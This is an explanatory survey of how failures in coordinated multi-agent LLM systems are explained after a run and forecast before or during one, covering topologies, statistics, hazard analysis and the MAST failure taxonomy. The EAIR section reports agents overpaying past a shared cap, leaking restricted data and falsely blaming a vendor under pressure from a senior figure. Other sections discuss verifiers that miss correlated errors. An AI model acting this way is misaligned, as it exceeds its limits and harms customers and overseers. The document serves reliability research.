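# Explaining and predicting failures in coordinated multi-agent LLM systems

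## What it means to predict a failure before or after it occurs

A coordinated multi-agent LLM system consists of two or more agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), that divide a task and depend on each other's messages or shared records to complete it. Developers use such systems for tasks such as writing software, searching the web and analysing financial documents. When a system fails, the cause may be a single agent or the way the agents passed work along. For example, a requirement that one agent understood may never reach the next. Some researchers read the records of finished runs to try to work out what went wrong. Others try to judge, before a run or partway through it, whether it is likely to fail. Both groups use the word "predict", but the first has the record of a finished run, while the second has at most part of one.

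### Agents and how they connect

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model receives a task and picks an action, such as a web search or a command to run. It then receives the result as text and picks its next action based on everything so far. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by four parts: the model that does the reasoning, the tool calls available to it, its memory, and a function from the history of actions and results to the next action. A system with one loop is a single-agent system, even if the model reviews its own work. In a system with two or more loops, each agent has its own history and can learn what another agent has learned only through a message or a shared record.

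A user asks a software team of three agents for a program that imports customer orders from a spreadsheet and skips any order already in the database. A planner turns the request into a specification, a coder writes the program, and a tester runs it on test cases. The tester is a verifier, an agent or program that checks another agent's output. Suppose the planner leaves the rule about existing orders out of the specification. The coder builds what the specification describes, the tester checks the program against that same specification, every test passes, and the user ends up with duplicate orders.

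Whether any agent in the team could have caught the omission depends partly on the topology, meaning which agents pass information to which. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes layered, centralized, decentralized and shared-message-pool structures. Kim and colleagues also use independent and hybrid structures.

| Topology | Who passes information to whom | The software team in this form |
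|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent works alone, and a last step gathers the outputs | Three agents each write the whole program, and a script collects the versions |
| Layered chain | Each agent passes its result to the next layer | Planner to coder to tester |
| Centralized | Messages go through an orchestrator | An orchestrator briefs the three agents and combines their work |
| Decentralized | Agents message each other directly | The three agents discuss the specification and the code until they agree |
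| Shared message pool | Agents post to a common store and read the posts relevant to their role | The planner posts the specification, and the coder and tester pick it up |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs, and some agents also talk directly | The orchestrator assigns work, while coder and tester exchange bug reports |

The independent form hardly counts as coordinated, but it gives experimenters a baseline in which the agents don't communicate. As *InconLens* (2026) describes it, an orchestrator breaks the request into intermediate goals, assigns them to worker agents, monitors progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

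Researchers do not apply these labels uniformly. The shared message pool in Guo and colleagues' scheme comes from MetaGPT, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies MetaGPT as hybrid because central operating procedures constrain agents that otherwise work separately. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses it as its example of a chain. Each label describes a real feature of the program, so a claim such as "chains lose requirements" means little without the rule used to decide what counts as a chain.

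Commercial systems mix the forms too. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, describes a lead agent that assigns work, teammates that message each other directly, and a shared task list. The teammates load the project's standing instructions and receive a starting prompt from the lead, but do not inherit the lead's conversation with the user. If the user mentioned duplicate orders only in that conversation, the coder will get that information only if the lead passes it on.

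A trace records the sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its contents as the agents and their roles, the time-stamped messages with sender and receiver, the tool results, and the state of the outside world. Even short runs leave a lot to read. In a sample session from OpenAI's developer guide *Tracing*, one agent and two helpers worked for 97 seconds and produced 11 groups of model responses and 10 tool calls. OpenAI's service assembles that trace only after the cycle of work has ended, and until then an observer has a stream of live events.

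### What counts as a failure, and what one might predict

A run fails if it does not complete its task or if it does harm. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, use only the first condition, defining a failure as a run that does not achieve the task's intended objectives. Harm matters too because agents act on real files and accounts. The coder might deliver a perfect import program but delete the live order table while clearing away test data. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, accordingly measure harm separately from task success. Both conditions also require a judge. The tester in the example passed the program but the user would not have, so whether the run counts as a success or a failure depends on whose verdict is recorded.

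Someone who sets out to predict failures could be after any of four things.

The simplest thing to predict is how often a system fails, which may be all a developer needs to know to choose between two designs. Kim and colleagues define the error rate as E = 1 − P, where P is the fraction of tasks that the system resolves. If the software team resolves 800 of 1,000 tasks, its error rate is 20%.

A second target for prediction is how the system fails. Researchers sort failures into recurring kinds called failure modes, such as ignoring another agent's input or stopping too early. The best-known list of these is Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, MAST. One goal of *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is to predict, from a configuration's specification alone, which of these modes it is most likely to show. Such a forecast could be right about the mode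 but give no useful estimate of the failure rate.

A failure rate is not enough to predict whether a particular run will fail. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, one agent may fail predictably on certain tasks while another fails equally often but at random. Their consistency measure captures this difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the probability that the system succeeds on a given task. If the software team always fails on the same fifth of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest, its consistency is 1, and anyone who has seen each task once can forecast every later run. If it instead fails on every task one time in five, the error rate is still 20%, but consistency drops to 0.36, and no forecast based on the task alone can do better than "20%" each time. That forecast would be perfectly calibrated, because the stated probability matches the observed frequency.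 But it would have no discrimination, the ability to give riskier runs higher scores than safer ones, which is what a warning system needs most.

The last target is the step where the run goes wrong. Researchers usually look for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In the example, this is the step where the planner writes the specification, although nothing looked wrong until the user opened the database.

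### The same word before and after the outcome

In machine learning, "prediction" can mean any output that a model produces for a case it has not seen, whether or not the case lies in the future. In this sense, a program that reads the trace of a failed run and identifies the planner as the cause "predicts" the responsible agent. This task is usually called failure attribution. Qi and colleagues write it as a function f(Ω, τ, q), where Ω is the system's configuration, τ the complete trace and q the user's request. The function returns an agent and a step if an evaluator has judged the run a failure, and nothing if the run succeeded. Because the outcome is already known, the task is to infer its cause rather than to forecast whether the run will fail.

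A forecast has less evidence to use than an explanation written after the failure. A forecast from design uses only the architecture, the models and the task (Ω and q). An online warning also uses the part of τ produced so far. When the planner has just handed over its specification, an online observer can compare it with the request and notice the missing rule. The observer will also notice a dozen other omissions, most of them harmless, without yet knowing which one will matter. Someone who reads the trace afterwards knows which one mattered, but hindsight bias can make that omission look more obvious than it was.

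*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) recounts that the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim equated explanation with prediction in 1948 and that later writers distinguished the two. Explanatory modelling looks back to test existing causal hypotheses, while predictive modelling looks forward to new observations. A model with high explanatory power may still predict poorly, partly because of what contributes to prediction error. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise in the outcome, the squared bias from using the wrong model, and the variance from estimating the model on a limited sample. Explanatory modelling tries to reduce bias, whereas predictive modelling tries to reduce bias and variance combined, and may do better with a simpler model that is wrong about the mechanism. A rule that uses only task length can therefore predict failure better than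 an accurate model of how forty features of a run combine to cause it.

### A worked example with 1,000 runs

Suppose the software team performs a handoff check in some runs but not others. In this check, the agent that receives a document compares it with the user's original request before starting work. Developers can add such checks to real systems. In Anthropic's agent teams, for example, a developer can attach a script that runs when an agent marks a task complete, blocks the completion and sends back feedback. The figures below are invented.

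| | Failed | Succeeded | All runs | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff check missing | 180 | 480 | 660 | 27% |
| Handoff check present | 20 | 320 | 340 | 6% |
| All runs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

The check is missing in 180 of the 200 failed traces (90%), but also in 480 of the 800 successful ones (60%). Learning that a run lacks the check therefore raises its predicted chance of failure from the base rate of 20% to 27%. An investigator who reads only the failed traces may well conclude that a missing check strongly predicts failure.

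The 90% figure is the probability that a failed run has the feature, but a forecaster needs the probability that a run with the feature will fail. Calculating that requires data on successful runs too. The feature occurs in 90% of failures and 60% of successes, so it is 1.5 times as common among failures, and observing it raises the odds of failure from 1:4 to 1.5:4. If it also occurred in 90% of successes, it would carry no information about whether a run will fail, even though the failed traces would look exactly the same. Some studies have good reason to leave out successes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) samples only runs of several rounds that ended in a wrong answer, which suits its purpose of following how errors spread through deliberation. Such a sample cannot be used to calculate the failure rate for runs with a given feature.

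The missing check would be a poor alarm. Stopping every run without it would catch 180 of the 200 failures but also stop 480 runs that would have succeeded. This rule classifies 500 of the 1,000 runs correctly, whereas always predicting success gets 800 right but catches no failures. The missing check could still help a developer who has time to review only some of the runs decide where to look first.

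The same feature may be a very good explanation of failures. Runs with the check fail only 6% of the time. If the check itself causes that lower rate, adding it to every run would prevent about 141 failures per 1,000 runs and leave about 59. Adding the check would then be well worth doing, even though its absence is a poor predictor of whether any one run will fail.

### Checking that the pattern is real

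The conclusion depends on that "if", which may be false. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 tasks are long and 400 are short, a third of the long ones fail with or without a check, and the short ones never fail. If the team skips the check on 540 of the long tasks and 120 of the short ones, the result is exactly the table above, but adding the check would prevent nothing. This is called confounding. A third factor, here task length, is associated with both the suspected cause and the outcome and makes the two look connected. Comparisons of architectures are especially vulnerable to confounding. Kim and colleagues object that earlier evaluations gave different architectures different prompts, tools or computing budgets. In the main set of traces that Liu and colleagues use, each framework comes with only one topology, so a difference between topologies there could equally be a difference between frameworks.

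A forecasting rule must also work on runs that were not used to build it. In held-out testing, researchers build the rule on part of the data and score it only on the rest. The meaning of the score depends on which data they hold out. New runs of familiar tasks make an easy test, and Liu and colleagues set a harder one by holding out every trace from an entire framework. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the construction of the held-out set, the mix of task difficulty, and the choice of judge among the things that can change which agent ranks first.

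Finally, two careful readers of the same trace may disagree about whether a check was "missing". Researchers therefore have several annotators label the same traces independently and report how far they agree beyond chance, often as Cohen's kappa, the measure that Cemri and colleagues use. If two annotators each mark 66% of runs as lacking the check, they would agree on about 55% of runs by chance. Actual agreement on 80% then gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A high kappa shows that annotators apply the label consistently, but they can still all be wrong, for instance if they all knew that the run had failed and went looking for a reason.

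## What theory and hazard analysis say before a system runs

Predicting failures from a system's design requires a reason to expect them before there are any traces to read. The best-known general reason comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a handful of small faults led to the meltdown of over half the reactor core. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the resulting theory, lists four failures, three of which had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures interacted in ways that nobody had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training and made things worse.

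Perrow traces accidents like this to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators anticipate. It tends to come with feedback loops, interacting controls, components that serve several functions, and operators who must infer the system's state from indirect readings. Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads before anyone can contain it, because steps cannot wait, their order is fixed and there is little slack. Nuclear plants have both properties, but a system can have one without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, people understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so an absent teacher does not bring it down.

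Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he thinks ordinary failures of a single component are vastly more frequent. His theory therefore supports the forecast that a system of this kind will eventually have an accident, but it gives little help in predicting which failures will combine to cause it. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he counted at least sixteen earlier serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more within five years. In 1984 he anticipated a major nuclear disaster in the next decade, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he denies that Chernobyl was a normal accident, the kind of accident his theory describes, because normal accidents happen even though everyone tries hard to be safe, and he blames Chernobyl on management.

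The two properties apply fairly easily to teams of agents. A shared message pool connects every agent that reads it, a reviewer that sends work back creates a feedback loop, and an orchestrator that receives only summaries has indirect information. The software team is tightly coupled if its import program runs on the live database as soon as the tests pass, and more loosely coupled if a person can delay it for a day. Perrow also describes a dilemma that applies to choosing a topology. Tight coupling calls for central control because only the top has a view of the whole, but complexity calls for local control because only those close to the work can make sense of an odd interaction. He found no clear way to have both, and prefers to divide the system into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest.

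### Whether anyone can measure the two properties

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers responded to Perrow by studying organisations that seemed dangerous but rarely had accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes a description of the best of them as "nearly error free". The researchers attributed this reliability to technical expertise, constant attention to small failures, and front-line staff who could depart from a rule when it made no sense. If they are right, two agent teams with the same topology could fail at quite different rates because of how people run them, and a forecast based on topology alone would miss the difference.

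Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that both normal accident theorists and high reliability theorists misclassified their examples. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the airspace into sectors with controlled handoffs and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. It is therefore a poor counterexample to Perrow's theory of normal accidents, and Perrow agrees that separation rules loosened the system. But his chart of systems also fits the accident record badly. It places nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. It places mining, which has a long history of deaths, in a safer part.

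One problem is that Perrow defined the properties loosely and rated whole industries at once. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote at length, he admits that he may have inferred the ratings from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents. If so, the ratings cannot be used to predict accidents, because they are already based on accident frequency. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, also calls the concepts ill-defined and adds that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record, however long, rules out a future normal accident. An analyst can also redraw the boundary of the system so that an accident does or does not count as one.

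Perrow cites a study of the petroleum industry in which Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker measured the complexity and coupling of individual chemical plants and, by his account, found support for the theory. Their approach is close to what Leveson and colleagues recommend, which is to rate the engineered features of each design instead of rating industries. The wider dispute continues, and Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, notes that its core arguments have been remarkably stable over the years. Anyone who wants to claim that complex, tightly coupled agent teams fail more often should first fix the scoring rule, then score each design without knowing its failure rate, and then count failures.

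### Failures without a faulty part

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that some accidents happen without the broken component that software engineers often look for. Her examples include the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight and of the Mars Polar Lander. In both cases the components met their specified requirements, but their behaviour caused the system as a whole to fail. She therefore explains these accidents as inadequate control over interactions. Making each part more reliable does not help much if every part already does what its designers asked.

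Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built an example with LLM agents in which five service agents deal in turn with the same customer. Each may pay compensation up to its own limit, and the company caps the total that one customer can receive. The agents can look up earlier payments, and a finance agent reviews larger requests. In 47 of 60 runs (78%), the combined payments exceeded the cap, even though agents could stay within their own limits. The simulated customer was an opportunist, which raises that figure. Still, a tester who examined each agent separately could pass all five and miss the problem.

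Leveson also doubts that most accidents have a single root cause. In 1995 an airliner turned towards mountains near Cali, Colombia, after its pilot typed "R" for a radio beacon when the flight computer needed "ROZO". She lists seven explanations that each logically account for the turn, including a rushed crew, inconsistent charts and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. The explanation an investigator calls the cause depends on where they stop looking, and someone who wants to assign blame tends to stop at a person. A hazard analyst trying to prevent another accident has reason to consider all seven.

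### Why the failure looks obvious afterwards

Perrow's own history of Three Mile Island includes warnings given before the accident, although he wrote in 1981 that the signals from a normal accident serve as warnings only in retrospect. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had written a memo describing the sequence, in which coolant escapes, pressure rises in one part of the system while it falls in the core, and the operators watch the wrong reading and cut back the emergency cooling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the memo by November 1977, and Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, had it eleven months before the accident. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, but their reactor was at about 9% of full power and was not damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then tried to get a warning sent to other plants,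 but it stalled inside the company.

So someone did foresee this accident, but it was hard to know that this memo, among all the others, was the one to act on. Utilities were sending the commission about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them. An observer of the software team has the same difficulty knowing which of the planner's omissions to act on.

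Once people know the outcome, they notice the warning that proved right more than the others. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, now called hindsight bias, in experiments in the 1970s. He gave people an account of a historical episode, told some of them how it ended, and asked them to judge how likely each possible ending was as if they did not know the outcome. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than those who did not.

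Investigators are subject to the same effect. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that American safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. The inspectors then returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. The accident may have revealed facts that explain some of this reversal, but probably not all of it. Perrow also complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them without visiting the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Those plants correspond to the 480 successful runs without a handoff check in the earlier example.

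### A simple model of how errors spread

None of this gives a failure rate. The simplest model that gives one has five agents in a chain. Each makes an error 5% of the time, independently of the others, and any error ruins the result. The run therefore succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, and fails 22.6% of the time. If a verifier checks each agent's output and catches 80% of the errors, and those errors are fixed, each agent passes on an error only 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.20). The chain then fails 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵).

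Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives general limits from similar arithmetic. The agents work in parallel on separate subtasks, and a last step combines their results. The amplification factor A is the team's probability of failure divided by that of one agent. If each of n agents errs with probability p and nothing checks their work, A = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p, which is at most n. If a central hub detects each error with probability d, A = (1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ)/p, which is at most n(1 − d).

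| Five agents, p = 5% | Team fails | Amplification | Banu's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 22.6% | 4.5 | 5 |
| Hub catches 80% of errors | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1 |

The limits assume that errors are independent across subtasks, that a single surviving error ruins the result, and that the hub detects errors at roughly the same rate in every subtask. The figures are the same for a chain if an early error always ruins the final product and the agents' own errors remain independent.

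The comparison with "one agent" sets a team that does five subtasks against an agent that does only one. A single agent that did all five, with the same 5% risk on each, would also fail 22.6% of the time. In this model, the extra failures come from the number of steps that must go right, and splitting the steps among agents does not itself add failures. Banu therefore treats the amplification that Kim and colleagues measured in real benchmarks as support for the ordering of the two designs, and warns against reading it as an estimate of n or d.

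A separate theorem in Banu covers the information lost when a sequential task is split. By the standard data processing inequality, a message cannot carry more information about a result than its sender had, and a summary usually carries less. In the software team, the coder and the tester cannot recover the missing rule about existing orders from the specification, however careful they are, so someone has to go back to the user's request.

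Using a single detection rate is also a strong simplification. The software team's tester compares the program with the specification, so it may catch the coder's errors well but be unable to catch the planner's. Suppose the checks in the chain of five catch none of the first agent's errors and 80% of everyone else's. The chain then fails 8.7% of the time instead of 4.9%, and most failures start with the first agent. The rate varied widely in the runs by Ma and colleagues. In a sales workflow, later steps stopped 60 of 96 cases of wrong information before it reached the customer. In another workflow, the agent that relayed a specialist agent's answers passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures of restricted data.

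### When agents make the same mistakes

The independence assumption is especially doubtful when the agents run on the same model. If a worker misreads an ambiguous instruction, a verifier built on the same model may well misread it in the same way and approve the work. Banu gives a formula for this case. Let p be the probability that the worker errs, q the probability that the verifier would let an error through, and ρ the correlation between the two. An error then gets past the check with probability

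pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With p = 5% and q = 20%, a fairly small correlation removes much of the benefit. The table applies the formula to each agent and its verifier, and treats the five pairs as independent.

| Correlation ρ | Errors that get past the check | Chain of five fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 16.8% |
| 0.46 (the maximum possible here) | 100% | 22.6% |

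At the maximum, the verifier misses every error the worker makes and is no use to the team. A developer could measure a catch rate of 80% on a random sample of planted errors and still have a team in the bottom row.

Correlated errors can sometimes reduce a chain's failure rate. If the five agents in the unchecked chain all made their errors on the same runs, the chain would fail only 5% of the time. Using one model throughout can therefore make a chain more reliable while making its verifiers less useful. Which effect is larger depends on the values of ρ, which have to be measured because Banu's formula does not supply them.

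Engineers learned long before language models that redundant components can fail together. Banu cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which independently developed versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Leveson and colleagues recount that the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger rested partly on a backup O-ring, but the failure of the main ring led to the failure of the backup. The backup had also made the decision-makers overconfident. Extra checks can also introduce new faults. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, where every software problem found in flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions. For agent teams, Banu suggests verifiers that use a different model or, better, a tool whose errors need not resemble a language model's.

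### Hazard analysis for agent teams

Hazard analysis examines a system's design for ways it could cause harm, ideally before the system runs. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has adapted it for organisations that control every LLM agent in a system. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), the analyst first matches the system to one of a few typical arrangements, such as an orchestrator with specialised delegates or a collaborative swarm, then uses that arrangement to identify which of six failure modes matter most. The examples in the last column apply these failure modes to the software team.

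| Failure mode | What happens | How it might look in the software team |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's lapse spreads and grows | The planner misreads a column, and the coder and tester build on the misreading |
| Communication failure | Agents lose or misread information, or talk in loops | The specification omits the rule about existing orders |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on similar models share a weakness | The coder and tester both mishandle the same date format |
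| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error instead of judging it independently | The tester drops a valid objection because the others disagree |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent wrongly assumes what another knows or will do | The planner assumes that the coder has read the user's request |
| Mixed motives | Agents that each pursue a sensible goal produce a poor joint result | The coder rushes to finish while the tester piles up trivial bug reports |

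The analyst then looks for evidence of how likely each mode is, using simulations, records of past operation, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Because no single method is reliable enough, Reid and colleagues want several methods to agree, and they want testing to proceed in stages so that exposure to possible harm increases gradually. They leave each organisation to judge how severe a failure would be, since that depends on what the system is for. The modes also overlap. If the planner leaves out a rule because it assumes the coder already has it, that is both a communication failure and a deficient theory of mind, so an analyst who forecasts one needs a criterion for telling them apart.

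The institute's follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), covers agents that interact with other organisations' agents. It distinguishes three tiers of governance. In the singular tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the federated tier, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure with no central authority. For each tier, it lists selected risks and controls and identifies who can act. For example, a company can rewrite the instructions of its own claims-processing agents, but not those of a stranger's agent on the open internet. Reid and colleagues say they weighted their selection by current evidence, and they don't claim it is complete.

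*EAIR*, from October 2026, is the most experimental of the three. Ma and colleagues define each risk by an operation and a property that the operation must preserve. In the compensation example, the operation is a series of payments and the property is that the total stays under the cap. They count a failure as an interaction failure only if the trace contains evidence that the property was lost and that a particular handoff, review or other contact between agents contributed to the loss. They list 13 such risks. For five of them, they built small simulated workplaces and ran ten models in them, for a total of 1,158 runs.

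All five risks occurred. Payments exceeded the shared cap in 78% of runs. Restricted data reached an unauthorised person in 78% of the 90 runs that tested delegation, and no agent in those runs used the available channel to ask what that person was allowed to see. About 62% of contract reviews went to an agent without access to the policy evidence it needed. The final email gave the wrong status for a discount in 25% of sales runs. In the incident review, agents wrongly blamed a vendor in 1.7% of runs when an intern made the accusation and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer.

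### Whether the lists predict anything

Ma and colleagues built each workplace so that a particular risk could arise in it, and they varied conditions such as pressure and authority to see what made it worse. A failure rate of 78% therefore shows that the risk is real and easy to provoke in that setting, but it is not an estimate of how often an ordinary company's agents will overpay a customer. Results also did not carry over well from one workplace to another, because the models' rankings on different risks correlated at only 0.36 on average. A developer who chose the safest model for payments would still know little about how it handles confidential data.

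*EAIR* comes closest to prediction in its test of repairs. An auditing agent diagnosed failures from the traces, a second agent changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. Ma and colleagues then ran each repaired workplace 20 more times with one model. The targeted failure appeared in only 3 of the 100 new runs, which is good evidence that the repairs worked in those workplaces. The auditing agent also reported 30 problems in the new runs that the repairs had not targeted. It reported another 29 findings from 100 traces in the collection behind Cemri and colleagues' MAST taxonomy, but those runs had already finished, so the findings were not predictions.

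To properly test how well a hazard list predicts failures, analysts would apply it to designs that nobody had run and write down which failures they expected in each and how often. Someone else would then run every design, including those the analysts considered safe, and count the failures. The *EAIR* experiments do not do this, and neither of the Gradient Institute's lists appears to have been tested this way. An untested list can still be useful, because asking whether the planner might leave something out takes little effort and may lead a developer to add the handoff check before the first run.

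## Patterns in labelled records of failed runs

Cemri and colleagues based their failure taxonomy, MAST, on records of past runs, whereas hazard lists are made by examining a design for possible failures. They collected 150 traces of programming and mathematics tasks from five frameworks (software packages for building or running agent teams). Six experts read the traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, without a prior list of failures. They noted each problem they saw, compared similar problems across frameworks, and stopped when more traces revealed no new kinds. This took each expert more than 20 hours and produced 14 failure modes in three categories.

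Three annotators then checked whether people could apply the definitions consistently. In each of three rounds they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements, and reworded, merged or dropped definitions. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, but it is based on at most 15 traces and on annotators who had spent about ten hours resolving disagreements. Another round, on two frameworks and two benchmarks not used to build the taxonomy, gave 0.79, which is probably closer to what a new team could expect.

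Labelling a large collection by hand would have taken too long, so Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some labelled examples to OpenAI's o1 model. It matched the experts on 94% of labels, but that figure overstates their agreement because most modes are absent from most traces. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. When o1 reported a mode, the experts agreed 83% of the time, and it found 77% of the modes they had marked. The model then labelled all 1,642 traces in the full collection, MAST-Data, which covers seven frameworks, and people also labelled 210 of those traces. Another model might have labelled the same runs differently, since *MAESTRO* (2026) finds that several LLM judges given identical answers and definitions disagree about fine-grained failure labels.

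### What the shares measure

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| | Ignoring task requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
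| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Guessing instead of asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

These figures, from the latest version of the paper, add up to 100%, so each must be a share of all labels, not of runs. Step repetition makes up 15.7% of labels, but it occurred in 96 of the 100 runs in one batch.

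The shares also depend on which runs were collected. Cemri and colleagues ran two frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, with two open models. Runs on the weaker model, CodeLlama, have 6.9 labels on average, compared with 2.5 for runs on Qwen2.5-Coder, so the average CodeLlama run counts nearly three times as much in the totals. A developer who uses a stronger model has little reason to expect the same mix of failures.

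The category names can mislead too. The largest mode under "inter-agent misalignment" is a mismatch between reasoning and action, which a single agent can commit on its own. Withheld information and ignored input, the two modes that most directly describe failed communication, together make up under 3% of labels. Handoffs may still cause more failures than this share suggests, because annotators label what they see in the trace, which may not be the cause. For example, a requirement lost in a handoff may later appear as a task violation or a bad check.

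Later papers often repeat the numbers without these qualifications. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the category shares from an earlier version, 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites MAST for the claim that multi-agent systems fail "in production" between 41% and 87% of the time. Cemri and colleagues measured those rates on benchmarks, and used different benchmarks for different frameworks, so the range doesn't describe live systems or rank designs fairly.

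### Using the labels to repair ChatDev

ChatDev simulates a software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. Its traces showed the product officer ending discussions before the chief executive had agreed to a decision. Cemri and colleagues first rewrote the role instructions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and told reviewers to look for edge cases. In a second version, they turned the one-way workflow into a loop that ends only when the technology officer confirms that the team has dealt with every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

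On 32 small programming tasks, the original system solved 8 (25.0%), the version with new instructions solved 11 (34.4%), and the version with the loop solved 13 (40.6%). On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the scores were 89.6%, 90.3% and 91.5%, in the same order. Both modified versions scored higher than the original on both sets, but the five extra small tasks solved by the version with the loop are too few to rule out chance.

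A similar experiment by Cemri and colleagues gives firmer evidence because they repeated it six times on 200 mathematics problems. They replaced a two-agent team in the AG2 framework with a solver, a coder and a verifier. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 88.8% with GPT-4o, but only from 84.8% to 85.5% with GPT-4, a difference that could easily be noise. Failed traces can suggest a useful repair, but the benefit of this one depended on the model.

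### The same failures in successful runs

Cemri and colleagues also compared how often each failure mode occurs in failed and successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling the LLM annotator which runs had succeeded. Their percentages correspond to 22 successful runs and 38 failed ones.

| Failure mode | Successful runs with it | Failed runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 4 of 22 (18%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
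| Ignoring task requirements | 6 of 22 (27%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 3 of 22 (14%) | 3 of 38 (8%) |
| Incorrect verification | 4 of 22 (18%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Not recognising completion | 0 of 22 | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Withholding information | 0 of 22 | 2 of 38 (5%) |

Verification failures also occur in successful runs, where incomplete verification was slightly more common than in failed runs. This makes sense because a poor check does no harm when the work is already right.

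Cemri and colleagues call the last two modes more "fatal" because they appear almost only in failed runs. There are too few cases to establish this. Even if not recognising completion had no connection with the outcome, all four cases of it would be among the 38 failures about 15% of the time.

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger collection of 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from MAST-Data. It used a language model to search the traces for local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, and found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Finding such an error raises the chance of failure only from 86%, the rate across all the runs, to 89%. The definition leaves out decisive errors, which are the most likely to predict failure, and the pooled figures mix easy and hard benchmarks. Still, a warning system that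 flagged every visible mistake would be nearly useless on these runs.

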